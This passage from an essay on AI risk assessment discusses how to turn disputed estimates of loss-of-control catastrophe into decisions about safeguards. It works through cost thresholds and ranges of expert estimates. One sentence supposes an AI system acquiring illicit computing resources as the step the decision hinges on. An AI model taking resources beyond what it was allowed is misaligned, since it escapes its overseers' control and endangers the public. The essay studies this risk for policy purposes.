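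An analyst using inversion can produce a range by repeating the calculation with different starting distributions and reporting the lowest and highest results, which requires no new theory of uncertainty. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) instead has assessors with different views discuss the evidence and revise their estimates to reduce extreme differences. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but if the evidence cannot settle the question, a narrower spread of estimates may give a false impression of knowledge.

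### Why decisions still need estimates

People have to decide about safeguards before anyone can settle these questions. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* argues that explicit models help to estimate the value of policies and let people on different sides see where they disagree. A decision about a safeguard implies a number for the risk even if nobody states one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that a government counts as a $10 trillion loss. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 0.2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

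A range of estimates is sometimes enough to settle a decision. If the safeguard cost only $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.02%, below the earlier example's whole range of 0.04% to 2%. Everyone on the panel should then support the safeguard, although their estimates differ by a factor of 50. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a similar approach in a paper on when to build superintelligence. He treats the probability of catastrophe as an input and works out the best decision for values from 1% to 99%.

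At a cost of $10 billion, the threshold of 0.2% lies inside the range, so the government needs another rule for choosing. It could take a weighted average of the estimates, which produces a single probability again. It could also guard against the worst case, or pay for evidence that might narrow the range. Cooke and Goossens hold that an uncertainty analysis is useful when plausible changes in the inputs could change the choice, but that it does not make the choice. Here the analyst can show that the decision depends on what would happen after an AI system acquired illicit computing resources, so evidence about that is worth paying for.

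As critics say, a single figure for loss of control can suggest far more knowledge than anyone has. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their cyber models for decisions yet, even though those models draw on much more data than loss-of-control models do. But decision-makers can't wait for a calibrated q, as the reply points out. The most defensible approach is to give a range, add a separate estimate for anyone who needs a single number, and state which starting distribution produced it.
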